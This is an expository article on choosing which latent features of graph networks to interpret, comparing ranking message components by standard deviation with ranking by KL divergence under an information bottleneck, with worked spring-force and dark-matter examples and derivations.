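# Choosing which latent features to interpret: ranking by standard deviation and ranking by KL divergence

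## Hidden messages and why some must be chosen

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of intermediate numbers, called hidden or latent features. Interpretability research tries to work out what these features represent. A network usually has many more of them than its task needs, so anyone studying them one at a time has to choose which to study. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) used two simple rules for this. One is to take the features whose values vary most over a sample of inputs (ranking by standard deviation). The other is to train the network so that each feature stays close to a fixed random distribution unless it carries information, and then take the features that depart furthest from that distribution (ranking by KL divergence).

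They applied these rules to networks that predict how particles move, and then looked for formulas that describe the chosen features. This setting is good for comparing the rules because the experimenters wrote the force law into the simulation and can check whether the chosen features match it. A review of the field, *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), still presents the method as a way to get a readable law out of a network's hidden numbers.

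### A graph network on springs

The networks are graph networks. A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some or all of them, and a graph network computes something for each edge and then something for each node. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) sets out the general form, with rubber balls on springs as its running example. Cranmer and colleagues simulate a very similar system, which in its smallest version has four particles moving in a plane, with a spring joining every pair. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) repeats the experiment and describes each particle by six numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one for charge and one for mass. The potential energy of a spring is (r − 1)², where r is the distance between the two particles, so the spring pulls them together when r is more than 1 and pushes them apart when r is less than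 1, with a force of 2|r − 1|. Charge has no effect here and is in the data only because other simulations in the set need it.

The network receives a snapshot of the four particles and predicts the acceleration of each, in three steps.

1. The edge model computes messages. Each particle has three neighbours, which makes twelve directed edges. For every edge the edge model, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 300 units, takes the six numbers of the receiving particle and the six of the sending particle and returns a vector of 100 numbers. This vector is the message, and each of its 100 coordinates is a component. The same edge model serves all twelve edges.
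2. The network sums the messages. For each receiving particle it adds the three incoming messages component by component, which leaves a single vector of 100 numbers. A sum comes out the same in any order, so it does not matter which particle comes first in the data.
3. The node model makes the prediction. This second neural network takes the 100 sums together with the receiving particle's own six numbers, and returns two numbers, the horizontal and vertical acceleration.

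Training adjusts both networks at once to shrink the average absolute difference between the predicted accelerations and the simulated ones. (The general form also allows for a global model, which computes one quantity for the whole system. The spring network does without it.)

The Newtonian calculation has the same structure. Suppose springs connect a particle of mass 2 at the origin to neighbours at (2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.8), which are at distances 2, 0.5 and 1. The first spring is stretched and pulls the particle with a force of (2, 0), the second is compressed and pushes it with a force of (0, −1), and the third is at its rest length and exerts no force. The forces add up to (2, −1), and dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of (1, −0.5). Each neighbour contributes two numbers here, but 100 in the network. The training data includes neither forces nor any information about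 what the extra components are for.

Cranmer and colleagues give a short argument, which they call rough, for why a message should resemble a force. Suppose the network predicts perfectly for any number of particles, ignoring mass. The node model must then turn one message into one force for a particle with one neighbour, and the sum of three messages into the sum of three forces for a particle with three. It can do both only if it treats messages additively, so that its output for a sum of messages equals the sum of its outputs for each. If the message also has exactly as many components as the force, and the node model's mapping can be inverted, then every message is a linear transformation of the force, meaning that each component is a fixed mixture of the force's horizontal and vertical parts. With 100 components the mapping cannot be inverted. A linear map from 100 numbers to two leaves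 at least 98 independent directions in which a message can change without affecting the prediction, so the messages can contain a lot of information unrelated to the force.

### Symbolic regression and what it costs

Researchers use symbolic regression to get from a message component to a law. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces given outputs from their inputs. Ordinary regression fits the constants in an equation whose form is fixed, while symbolic regression also searches for the form. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, an open-source program that does this with an evolutionary algorithm. PySR stores each formula as a tree, with operators such as + and × at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. It draws a few formulas at random from a population, usually picks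 the fittest, and makes a random change to a copy of it, such as swapping one operator for another or exchanging branches with a second formula. The changed copy then replaces the oldest member of the population. PySR also periodically simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants. By default, it evolves 40 populations of 1,000 formulas each in parallel.

The search returns the most accurate formula found at each level of complexity (roughly, the number of symbols). A common rule is to choose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per added unit of complexity. In one search by Tan and colleagues, the error was 0.0260 at complexity 16, 0.0128 at complexity 18 and 0.0125 at complexity 20. This gives the formula at complexity 18, since adding two more units barely reduces the error.

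The network makes this search feasible. Cranmer and colleagues gave the raw features of every particle to Eureqa, an older search program, and it returned formulas that fitted very poorly. The search is hard because an acceleration combines two unknown functions, one for the pairwise interaction and one applied to the sum of the interactions. If each has a billion candidate formulas, a joint search faces a billion times a billion combinations. A trained graph network has already separated the two functions, so a researcher can search for each one alone, with two billion candidates in total. For the interaction, the researchers recorded the edge model's inputs and the value of one component on 5,000 random examples. They replaced the raw positions with the horizontal displacement, the vertical displacement and the distance, then searched for a formula that gives the component's value.

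Even so, each search is hard. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (2022) proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every instance. In *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026) report that the longest formula in a standard benchmark is a tree of 40 nodes, which can be labelled with operators and variables in about 1.4 × 10³² ways. Their program nevertheless recovered all 120 of the benchmark's noiseless equations, so the hardness of the general problem doesn't prove that a particular law can't be found.

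Tan and colleagues needed about ten minutes on an Apple M4 Max processor to fit the edge model, with a separate formula for each component and at most two components per network. At that rate, fitting all 100 components would take between eight and seventeen hours, depending on whether the ten minutes covers one component or two. That is inconvenient, especially for someone comparing dozens of networks, but feasible.

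More seriously, most of the work would be pointless, because a search returns a formula even when there is nothing to find. For a component that never changes, it returns a constant, and for a component with some leftover jitter, it returns whatever fits the jitter. In a network that Cranmer and colleagues trained on a dark matter simulation, one component out of 100 had a standard deviation of about 10⁻² and the other 99 were below 10⁻⁸, so 99 of the formulas would have described nothing. In the spring case, a person would have to read 100 formulas to find a force that needs only two numbers.

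### The statistical terms

The standard deviation measures how far a set of values typically lies from its mean, or average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If a component takes the values 1, 1, 5 and 5 on four edges, its mean is 3, every value lies 2 away from it, and the standard deviation is 2. A component that takes the value 3 on all four edges has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0. The variance is the square of the standard deviation (4 for the first component), so ranking components by either one gives the same order.

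A normal distribution is a bell curve fully determined by its mean and variance. In the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1, about 68% of draws fall between −1 and 1. KL ranking uses the standard normal as its prior, the fixed distribution that a component follows when it carries no information about the input.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more probable a value is under the first distribution than under the second, averaged over values drawn from the first. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. A normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1 lies 0.5 nats from the prior, and one with mean 3 and variance 1 lies 4.5 nats from it. Computing the divergence for a component requires a distribution rather than a single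 value. In networks built for KL ranking, the edge model therefore returns a mean and a variance for every component, which makes 200 numbers per edge instead of 100. During training, the network draws each component's value from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the simulations, each particle's charge is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A component that always equalled the sending particle's charge would remove all uncertainty about it, so their mutual information would be the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 nats. If the component were independent of the charge, their mutual information would be 0 nats.

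### Four things that "important" can mean

A researcher who calls a component important may mean that its values vary, that it carries information about the input, that the rest of the model uses it, or that a person can interpret it. These meanings are easy to confuse, but the charge example shows how they differ. If component 40 of the spring network always equals the sending particle's charge, it has a standard deviation of 1, carries 0.69 nats of information about the input, and is easy to interpret. But spring forces do not depend on charge, so a well-trained node model should make the same prediction whatever value component 40 takes.

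A feature can also matter a lot while varying very little. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that gives yes-or-no answers about two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated nonlinear one. The network gets both right on every held-out example, and its last layer does the same kind of job for each, but the simple feature explains over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output and the complicated one only about 5%. The paper that first reported these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), therefore distinguishes a feature's computational role, which is what it contributes to the output once the network has computed it, from its strength, which is the share of variance it explains. The features in these experiments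 are spread over many hidden units, so the result does not carry over directly to single message components, but it is a reason not to assume that variance measures how much a feature is used.

Information is a somewhat better criterion, but not by much. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that a model can use a property only if its hidden numbers contain information about it, but the model may not use all the information they contain. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in image models that count objects. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that try to read the count off the hidden numbers, and also swapped hidden numbers between runs to see whether the prediction changed. In the final layer, the probes read the count off the object positions with high accuracy, but swapping those numbers no longer affected the answer. In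 the middle layers, swapping flipped the answer even though the probes recovered little. The information was presumably there and the probes were too weak to find it, so this result doesn't show that a model can use a property its hidden numbers don't contain. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that many probes can reach the same accuracy while picking out different directions, so accuracy alone does not reveal which of these directions, if any, the model uses.

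Readability depends partly on the reader. Tan and colleagues take interpretability in physics to mean concise equations in variables whose physical effects people already understand. Cranmer notes that a formula containing a dilogarithm (a special function) may look ordinary to a particle physicist and very strange to someone who studies fluids. A model can use a component that no short formula describes.

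Standard-deviation ranking orders the components by how much their values vary over a sample of inputs. KL ranking orders them by the average KL divergence of each component's distribution, given the input, from the prior. This average is an upper limit on the information the component carries about the input. In the spring case, *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a tutorial for Tan and colleagues' SymTorch software, keeps the top two components under either rule because the simulation is two-dimensional.

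The interpreter, however, wants to know which components the model uses, and hopes that those will be readable. Both rules rank components from the edge model's output alone, without involving the node model, but whether a component is used depends on what happens after the edge model. Cranmer and colleagues nonetheless infer use from rank when they write that they consider the top-ranked features to be "containing information used by the GN" (graph network).

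If anything justifies that step, it is how the network was trained. Suppose training penalizes what the messages contain, either with the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of every component, or with the KL penalty that goes with KL ranking. Component 40 would then add to the penalty on every edge without improving any prediction, so training should tend to suppress it, and the components that remain are more likely to be in use. Cranmer and colleagues also applied standard-deviation ranking to a network trained without such a penalty. Nothing in that training would suppress component 40, and it could rank near the top.

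## Ranking by standard deviation

Standard-deviation ranking is a short calculation on a network that has finished training.

1. Take a sample of inputs, for example 1,000 snapshots of the four-particle spring system.
2. Run the edge model on every edge and record the message. Each snapshot has twelve edges, so this gives a table of 12,000 rows (one per edge) and 100 columns (one per component).
3. Compute the standard deviation of each column.
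4. Sort the columns from the largest standard deviation to the smallest.
5. Keep the top D, where D is the number of dimensions the particles move in, 2 or 3.

Cranmer and colleagues compare all D of these components with the true forces, but search for a formula only for the first. Tan and colleagues search for a formula for each of the top two, which they pick with SymTorch's get_importance function. A component's average does not affect its rank, so one that equals 50 on every edge comes last.

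The table holds single messages, but the node model receives only their sums, and ranking the components by standard deviation can give a different order for each. A component that depends only on the receiving particle has the same value on all three incoming edges, so the standard deviation of its sum is three times that of the component itself. If the three values are independent, the factor is only about 1.7.

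### Rescaling a component

*Pruning Demo*, a SymTorch tutorial, defines the important components as the ones the model uses most in predicting the output, and gives this reason for ranking them by standard deviation: "These would vary most with differences in the input." However, in a network trained without a penalty on its messages, how much a component varies is close to arbitrary.

Suppose component 12 of a spring network has a standard deviation of 0.5. The last layer of the edge model computes this component as a weighted sum of 300 hidden units plus a constant. If we multiply those 300 weights and the constant by 100, component 12 becomes 100 times as large on every edge, and so does its sum at every node. The first layer of the node model multiplies that sum by another 300 weights, one for each of its hidden units. If we divide these weights by 100, each hidden unit receives the same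 input as before. Every prediction stays the same, but component 12 now has a standard deviation of 50 and has probably moved to the top of the ranking.

The same change works for any component and any factor other than zero. As long as every component varies at least a little, someone could choose 100 factors that put the components in any order they liked, without altering a single prediction. The order therefore can't depend only on what the network computes. (Principal components, which rank directions rather than single coordinates by variance, depend on scale in the same way.)

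The prediction error is the same at every scale, so it does not lead training to favour one over another. Cranmer and colleagues also add a penalty on the network's weights, equal to 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their squares, which does change with scale but is very weak. If the 300 weights that produce component 12 are each about 0.05 in size, multiplying them by 100 raises the penalty by about 0.000075, while the test error of the unpenalized two-dimensional spring network is 0.047. The scale of a component therefore depends mostly on the random starting weights and the path training happened to take.

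One remedy is to multiply each component's standard deviation by the size of the weight that the next layer gives it. Rescaling a component does not change this product, because one factor grows as the other shrinks. In the *Pruning Demo*, the first part of the network turns five inputs into 32 hidden numbers, of which pruning leaves two, and the second part is a single linear layer that combines those two into one output. The tutorial's fitted formulas and errors imply standard deviations of about 3.0 for component 21 and 2.8 for component 0, so the two look about equally important. But the output layer multiplies component 21 by 0.178 and component 0 by −0.104, so a change of one standard deviation moves the output by about 0.53 for component 21 and 0.29 for component 0. The product is harder to define for a graph network, because the node model is not linear and a component's effect can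 vary between inputs.

### What the L1 penalty changes

The L1 penalty puts a price on size. For the networks trained with it, Cranmer and colleagues minimize

prediction error + 0.01 × (message size) + 10⁻⁸ × (sum of squared weights),

where the message size is the sum of the absolute values of a message's 100 components, averaged over all edges. The copy of the charge in component 40 would add 0.01 to this total, which is a lot next to the test error of 0.045 for the spring network trained with the penalty.

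The penalty also pushes unused components almost to zero, because it pulls equally hard on components of every size. Shrinking a component from 0.02 to 0.01 reduces the penalty as much as shrinking it from 1.01 to 1.00. A penalty on the square of the component would pull less as the component got smaller, and would leave many small values. A video by Cranmer and colleagues shows the 15 largest components of a spring network, ranked by standard deviation, during training. Most of them shrink toward zero, and the two largest become almost exact mixtures of the force's horizontal and vertical parts.

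(The weight of 0.01 doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. Tan and colleagues use it too, but they define the divisor as the total number of entries in the messages instead of the number of edges. Taken literally, this makes their penalty 100 times weaker for messages with 100 components.)

The remaining components still have no fixed scale. Multiplying a component by 100 now increases the L1 penalty, but dividing it by 100 and multiplying the node model's weights by 100 reduces the penalty, again without changing any prediction. With only the L1 penalty, the messages could keep shrinking and the weights could keep growing forever, but the weight penalty eventually stops this.

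A simplified calculation shows where. Let t be the average absolute size of a component, and let g be the overall size of the weights that the node model's first layer applies to it (the square root of the sum of their squares). Rescaling changes t and g but not their product u, which measures how strongly the component affects that layer. Leaving out the edge model's own weights, which matter very little here, the part of the total that depends on scale is

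0.01 t + 10⁻⁸ u²/t².

This is smallest when t³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ u². The component settles at a size of about 0.013 if u is 1, and at four times that size if u is 8. In this idealized case, a component with more effect on the node model's first layer ends up larger, which is the strongest justification for ranking components by size in a network trained this way.

Relying on this calculation has two problems. First, later layers of the node model can cancel or ignore what the first layer receives, so u isn't the same as an effect on the prediction. Second, training may not reach the resting point. In a two-dimensional spring network trained with the L1 penalty, the formula for the top component has coefficients of about 0.6 and 1.4, so the component is a mixture of the two parts of the force at roughly three quarters of full strength. This is far larger than the calculation gives for weights of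 ordinary size. Very large weights make a prediction sensitive to tiny errors in a message, which may slow the shrinking. A large gap between two components in such a network is therefore good evidence that the smaller one is idle, but when one component is only twice as large as another, the difference may come from how training went.

### The dark matter network

The rule's clearest result comes from a problem where nobody knew the law in advance. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network on a simulation of the universe's dark matter, which gathers into clumps called halos. The network predicted the overdensity at each of 215,854 halos, which is the fraction by which the local density of matter exceeds the average. Edges joined all pairs of halos within 50 distance units (about 150 million light years), and the edge model received the position, velocity and mass of both halos. Training used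 the L1 penalty with its usual weight.

This network ended up with one component at a standard deviation of about 0.01 and 99 below 0.00000001, at least a million times smaller. Nobody had to supply D, because any cutoff between these values selects the same component. Rescaling isn't a serious worry here either. For one of the 99 to affect the prediction as much as the top component, the node model would need weights on it about a million times larger. The weight penalty would add 25 to the loss for a single weight of 50,000, while the prediction errors in this study are around 0.1.

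The researchers then searched for one formula for this component and another for the node model. Put together, they give

overdensity = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M),

where M is the mass of the receiving halo and e is a sum over its neighbours. Each neighbour contributes (C₄ + its mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × its distance)^C₇), and the C's are fitted constants. The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbour's contribution is nearly constant up to a certain distance and then drops off sharply. The sum is therefore close to adding up the nearby mass inside a fixed radius, plus a fixed amount for each halo. This resembles the formula the researchers had designed by hand, which adds up the mass within 20 distance units.

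The new formula has an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for the hand-designed one and 0.421 for predicting the same value everywhere. When the researchers repeated the analysis without masses, they got a similar formula in which the relative speed of two halos replaces mass, with an error of 0.120. The search also returned the same form when they left the densest 20% of halos out of training. On those halos, the formula had an error of 0.089 and the network had an error of 0.142. These results would be hard to get from a component that the network didn't use, but they don't establish that the formula is the true relation, which remains unknown.

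### Dependence on the sample

A component's standard deviation depends on the set of inputs used to compute it, so a different set can give a different ranking. This matters little for springs, whose force changes gradually with distance. It matters much more for a 1/r² force like gravity, which becomes very large when two particles come close together.

In the simulations, rare close encounters account for nearly all of the variation in the force between particles. Each coordinate of every particle starts as a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the simulation adds 0.01 to each distance so that no force is infinite. In two dimensions, the median starting distance between two particles is about 1.7, at which two particles of mass 1 attract each other with a force of about 0.36. But the standard deviation of the horizontal part of the force, over all pairs, is about 20. Pairs closer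 than 0.1 make up one pair in 400 and account for about 98% of the variance, and half of the variance comes from pairs closer than 0.01, which make up one pair in 40,000.

A sample of 1,000 snapshots contains 6,000 pairs, so it usually has no pair closer than 0.01. Most samples of this size will give a standard deviation well below 20, but an occasional one will give a much higher value. The masses add to the spread because they follow a log-normal distribution, with half the particles below a mass of 1 and a few very heavy. Tan and colleagues generated data with the same code. To show the scale of the prediction errors, they list a variance of about 98,600 for the 1/r² force and about 56 for springs.

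The choice of sample can reverse a ranking. For example, a network might split the 1/r² force between two components, one that responds only when particles are closer than 0.1 and one that handles all other distances. In a sample with no close encounters, the first component never changes, so it ranks last. Over all pairs, it varies more than six times as much as the second and ranks first. Each ranking is correct for its sample, and a researcher should choose between them based on whether the question is about ordinary motion or near-collisions.

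The L1 penalty does little to suppress a component of this kind, because the penalty depends on average absolute size, while the standard deviation depends on squares. A component that equals 20 on one edge in 400 and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 1. A component that equals −1 on half the edges and 1 on the other half has about the same standard deviation, but its penalty is 20 times as large. Computing the ranking on several separate samples is an easy way to check whether the same components consistently rank highest.

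### Pruning during training

Tan and colleagues rank components during training. Their method, called pruning, starts with 100 components and removes the ones that vary least, a few at a time. To measure the variation, they run 10,240 randomly chosen validation points through the edge model. They remove a component by setting it to zero on every edge rather than to its average, a choice that matters when removal serves as a test. The number of components follows a cosine curve, falling slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end, and reaches its final value 65% of the way through training.

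According to SymTorch's source code, pruning from 100 components to 2 leaves 85 after a quarter of the pruning period, 51 at the halfway point and 16 after three quarters. Tan and colleagues train for 100 passes through the data and end pruning 65% of the way through, so they are down to two components by pass 65. The slow start seems sensible, because early in training the standard deviations still largely reflect the random starting weights. By default, the software instead uses an exponential curve that ends halfway through training and leaves only 19 components at the midpoint of the pruning period, although the *Pruning Demo* describes the cosine curve as the default. Anyone repeating the experiment has to set both the cosine curve and the 65% by hand.

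Each time the pruning function runs, it computes the standard deviation of every component, including those it removed earlier, and makes a new list of the ones to keep. A removed component can therefore come back. The prediction error no longer affects its own weights in the last layer, but the hidden layers below keep changing, so its standard deviation can still rise or fall. The list can change even after the number of components has reached its target, if the user keeps calling the function.

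The networks that Tan and colleagues prune have no L1 penalty, so the rescaling argument applies to every removal, and pruning can remove a component that the node model relies on just because it is small. The network may recover, because it keeps training and can move the lost information into the remaining components. By the end, the node model has only two components to learn from, so if it makes good predictions that depend on forces it can't otherwise know, it must be using the information in those components. On springs, the pruned network has a test error of 0.23, compared with 0.24 for the network with all 100 components and 0.16 for one built with two components from the start. Symbolic regression also recovers the force law from the pruned network. These results are evidence that training under pruning works, but they are much weaker evidence that the ranking picked the right components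 along the way, because a different pair might have ended up working as well.

Tan and colleagues say that pruning has an advantage over building the network with two components from the start, because nobody needs to know the dimension of the system beforehand. They also describe it as "automatically discovering the optimal dimension". But the software's setup function requires a target dimension, target_dim, and calculates the whole schedule from it before any pruning happens. The procedure doesn't use the prediction error or a gap between the standard deviations to decide when to stop. In the particle experiments, the final number of components was the dimension of the simulation, which the researchers already knew.

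The *Pruning Demo* shows what can happen when the target is higher than the number of components the network needs. Its training data comes from the formula 2.5x₀² − 1.3 sin x₄ plus a little noise, and the user sets the target to 2, one component for each term. But the network has only one output, so its first part could compute the whole formula and pass it on as a single number. It comes close to doing this. Component 21 alone, multiplied by a constant, reproduces 99.8% of the variance of the network's output, and a second component survives only because the target is 2.

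A researcher who didn't know the dimension could set the target to 1 and record the prediction error as the components disappear. If the error stayed low down to three components and jumped at two, the system would probably need three. Training separate networks with one, two, three or four components from the start would also show how many are needed, but it would take more training runs. The L1 penalty comes closer to what Tan and colleagues claim for pruning, because training determined the number of components in the dark matter network without anyone having to set it.

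## Ranking by KL divergence from a prior

The L1 penalty grows with the size of a message, so dividing a component by 100 lowers the penalty without removing any information. An information bottleneck penalizes the information itself. KL ranking requires a network trained with this second penalty, and ranks the components by how much each one adds to it.

### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced the idea. They start from a signal x and a second variable y that determines which parts of x matter. If x is a recording of speech, y might be the transcript. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the recording, so a summary of the recording can be very short and still contain every word. They look for the summary z that minimizes

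I(z; x) − β I(z; y),

where I is mutual information and β sets how much the second term counts. At β = 0, the best summary is the same for every signal. As β grows, the summary becomes more detailed.

In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) adapted this to neural networks. They put β on the other term and maximized I(z; y) − β I(z; x), so a larger β means more compression instead of less. Cranmer and colleagues use β the same way. In their spring network, x is the pair of particles on an edge, z is the message, and y is the acceleration of the receiving particle.

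Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, because it depends on how z is distributed over all possible inputs. Alemi and colleagues therefore replace each term with a bound. For the first term, a second network predicts y from z, and the quality of its predictions gives a lower limit on I(z; y). For the second, they substitute a fixed prior for the unknown overall distribution of z. The average KL divergence from that prior is an upper limit on I(z; x). Training then minimizes

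prediction loss + β × (average KL divergence from the prior).

In their experiments on handwritten digits, the networks had to recognize each digit from 256 noisy hidden numbers. With β at 0.001, the network misread 1.13% of the test images, compared with 1.38% for a similar network without a bottleneck. The error rate rose sharply when β exceeded about 0.01, because the hidden numbers then carried less than the 2.3 nats needed to tell ten digits apart. As β approached zero, the noise shrank until the network was almost deterministic.

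### Noisy messages

Cranmer and colleagues apply the bottleneck to every message. For each component, the edge model returns the mean μ and the logarithm of the variance σ². It returns the logarithm because a network can output negative numbers, which aren't valid variances. The network then sends μ + σε, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ε is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. Because ε doesn't depend on the network's weights, we can calculate during training how a small change in μ or σ would change the prediction.

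The loss has the same form as with the L1 penalty, except that the KL divergence, summed over the 100 components and averaged over edges, replaces the message size. The weight of the KL term, β, is 1 instead of 0.01.

The L1 penalty pushes an unused component toward 0, while the KL penalty pushes it toward the prior, with μ = 0 and σ = 1 on every edge. The node model receives pure noise from a component that matches the prior.

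To produce the ranking, a researcher runs the trained edge model on a sample of edges, computes each component's KL divergence on every edge, averages it over the edges, and sorts the components by their averages. Computing the divergence requires no random draws because it depends only on μ and σ.

### The KL formula

For a component with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence from the standard normal prior is

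KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The formula follows from the definition of KL divergence. At a value z, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is −½ ln σ² − (z − μ)²/(2σ²) + z²/2. Over many draws of z, (z − μ)² averages σ² and z² averages μ² + σ². Substituting these averages gives the formula.

An idle component, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, has a divergence of 0. The divergence is about 1.81 nats when μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, and 4.5 nats, as given earlier, when μ = 3 and σ = 1. A component that is noisier than the prior, with μ = 0 and σ = 3, has a divergence of about 2.90 nats.

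*Metabolic cost of information processing in Poisson variational autoencoders* (Vafaii and Yates, 2026) splits the Gaussian formula into a term for moving the mean and a term for changing the variance. With a standard normal prior, these are ½μ² and ½(σ² − 1 − ln σ²). The first grows with the square of the mean. The second grows much more slowly as the noise shrinks, since halving an already small σ adds only about 0.69 nats. Sending a value far from zero therefore adds much more to the KL divergence than sending a value precisely.

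Cranmer and colleagues omit the −1 from the formula in both the loss and the ranking. Their ranking formula, μ² + σ² − ln σ², also omits the factor of ½, so it equals twice the true divergence plus 1. Neither omission changes the order of the components, and the missing constant doesn't affect training. But the constant matters if the values are read as amounts of information. For example, the loss formula gives a divergence of 50 nats for a message with 100 idle components, when the true value is 0.

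### How much of the score is information

A component's score is its KL divergence averaged over edges. To see how this relates to information, let q(z|x) be the component's distribution on an edge with input x, q(z) its overall distribution over all edges, and p(z) the prior. For any value z,

ln [q(z|x) / p(z)] = ln [q(z|x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / p(z)].

Now average both sides over edges and over draws of z. The left side becomes the score. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information between the input and the component. The second depends on the input only through z, so it becomes the KL divergence of the overall distribution from the prior. The result is

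score = mutual information + KL divergence of q(z) from p(z).

Hoffman and Johnson (2016), in *ELBO surgery*, derived this for variational autoencoders, which are networks that turn each input into noisy hidden numbers and reconstruct the input from them. The last term can't be negative, so the score is an upper limit on the information. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, proved the same limit and showed that the score equals the information only when the prior matches the overall distribution. They called the average divergence the rate, because it measures the extra length needed to encode the component's values with a code designed for the prior.

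Three components, all with σ = 0.1, show how loose the limit can be:

- The mean of the first varies from edge to edge and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.99. Its overall distribution is then exactly the prior. It scores 2.30 nats, all of which is information.
- The second copies the sending particle's charge, so its mean is −1 or 1. It scores 2.31 nats but carries only 0.69 nats of information. The other 1.61 nats arise because its values form two narrow peaks instead of a bell curve.
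- The third has a mean of 0 on every edge. It scores 1.81 nats and carries no information at all. (A component with a constant mean of 3 would score even higher, and it wouldn't carry any information either.)

The gap can be large in trained networks too. Hoffman and Johnson trained variational autoencoders on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The average divergence was 7.41 nats with two hidden numbers, of which 7.20 were information, and 19.17 nats with ten, of which 10.82 were information. These are totals for all the hidden numbers, so part of the gap may come from dependence between them. Information about which of the 60,000 images went in also can't exceed the natural logarithm of 60,000, about 11.0 nats, and the larger network was close to this limit. With more images, some of the mismatch with the prior would count as information instead.

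A low score is much easier to interpret. The network draws the noise for each component separately, so a component with a score of 0.01 nats can add at most 0.01 nats to the information the other 99 components carry about the edge. A component with a score of 0 is pure noise and gives the node model no information about the edge, alone or in combination with other components. A small standard deviation doesn't justify such a strong conclusion, since the node model may multiply a small component by a large weight.

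Researchers still use these scores, for example to examine the messages that simulated agents send each other. Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) trained agents to send messages of 32 numbers, with β set to 0.001 (*Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth*). They plotted the average KL divergence of each number from a standard normal prior for three training methods. Their method had the lowest average, which they interpret as a more compact message.

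That interpretation is plausible, but the plot can't show how much of the divergence is information and how much is mismatch with the prior. The comparison is also harder because the method generates the 32 numbers in sequence, and each can depend on earlier ones. A number that only repeated an earlier one would still have a high divergence, although it would add little to the message.

### Why the model's use of a component affects its noise

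The score describes what the edge model sends, but it can also reflect how much the node model relies on a component, because training adjusts the noise to balance the KL penalty against prediction error. Reducing the noise raises the KL penalty, while adding noise makes predictions worse if the node model uses the component.

Suppose that disturbing a component by a small amount δ raises the prediction loss by ½sδ², where s is the component's sensitivity. (A disturbance may also have an effect proportional to δ, but noise is equally likely to push the component up or down, so this cancels on average.) Noise with variance σ² then raises the loss by ½sσ² on average. Adding the KL charge, the part of the total that depends on the noise is

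½sσ² + ½β(σ² − ln σ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives s + β − β/σ² = 0, so the best noise variance is

σ² = β / (β + s).

If the node model ignores the component, s is 0 and the best variance is 1, the same as the prior's. As s grows, the best variance shrinks toward 0. The edge model computes the noise level, but training sets that level according to how the node model uses the component.

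*On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (Kumar and Poole, 2020) derives the best noise covariance for any number of components. It is (I − H/β)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the log-probability of the correct output with respect to the hidden numbers. With one component, H is −s and the expression reduces to β/(β + s). Kumar and Poole's networks reconstruct their input, but the derivation doesn't depend on what the output is, so it also applies to a network that predicts accelerations.

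Noise is only one part of the score, which also includes the average of ½μ². That part could spoil the ranking if the scale of the means were as arbitrary as it is without a penalty. Here, however, the KL charge fixes the scale. Suppose we multiply a component's mean and noise by c and divide the node model's weights on it by c. The predictions stay the same, but the average divergence becomes

½(c²A − ln c² − ln σ² − 1),

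where A is the average of μ² + σ² before the change and the noise is the same on every edge. This is smallest when c²A = 1. Training should therefore bring the average of μ² + σ² to 1 for every component, used or not. At that scale the score simplifies to −½ ln σ², and with the best noise variance it becomes

score = ½ ln(1 + s/β).

| Sensitivity s | Best noise σ | Score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
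| β | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 3β | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 9β | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 99β | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 999β | 0.03 | 3.45 |

Ranking by KL divergence is better justified than ranking by standard deviation is, even with the L1 penalty. A component's score rises with its sensitivity, and rescaling components can't change the order without raising the loss. Differences between scores look small because scores grow logarithmically when s is large, so a component ten times as sensitive scores only about 1.15 nats more.

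The sensitivity s can also differ from edge to edge. If a component carries part of a force, the node model has to divide it by the receiving particle's mass m, so with a squared-error loss, s is 1/m². With β at 0.01, the best σ is about 0.05 for a mass of 0.5 and about 0.20 for a mass of 2. The edge model receives the mass as an input and can adjust the noise to it. The score averages over edges, so like the standard deviation, it depends on which edges are in the sample.

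### When the derivation holds

The derivation assumes that the loss is quadratic around the current value of the component. Kumar and Poole point out that this approximation works well if the noise is small, as it is when β is small, or if the loss has little curvature beyond the quadratic term. They checked the result on handwritten digits, and in many examples the inverse of the noise covariance had a structure similar to that of the matrix of sensitivities, as the formula predicts. Their approximate loss was also close to the true loss over a wide range of β, and closest when β was small.

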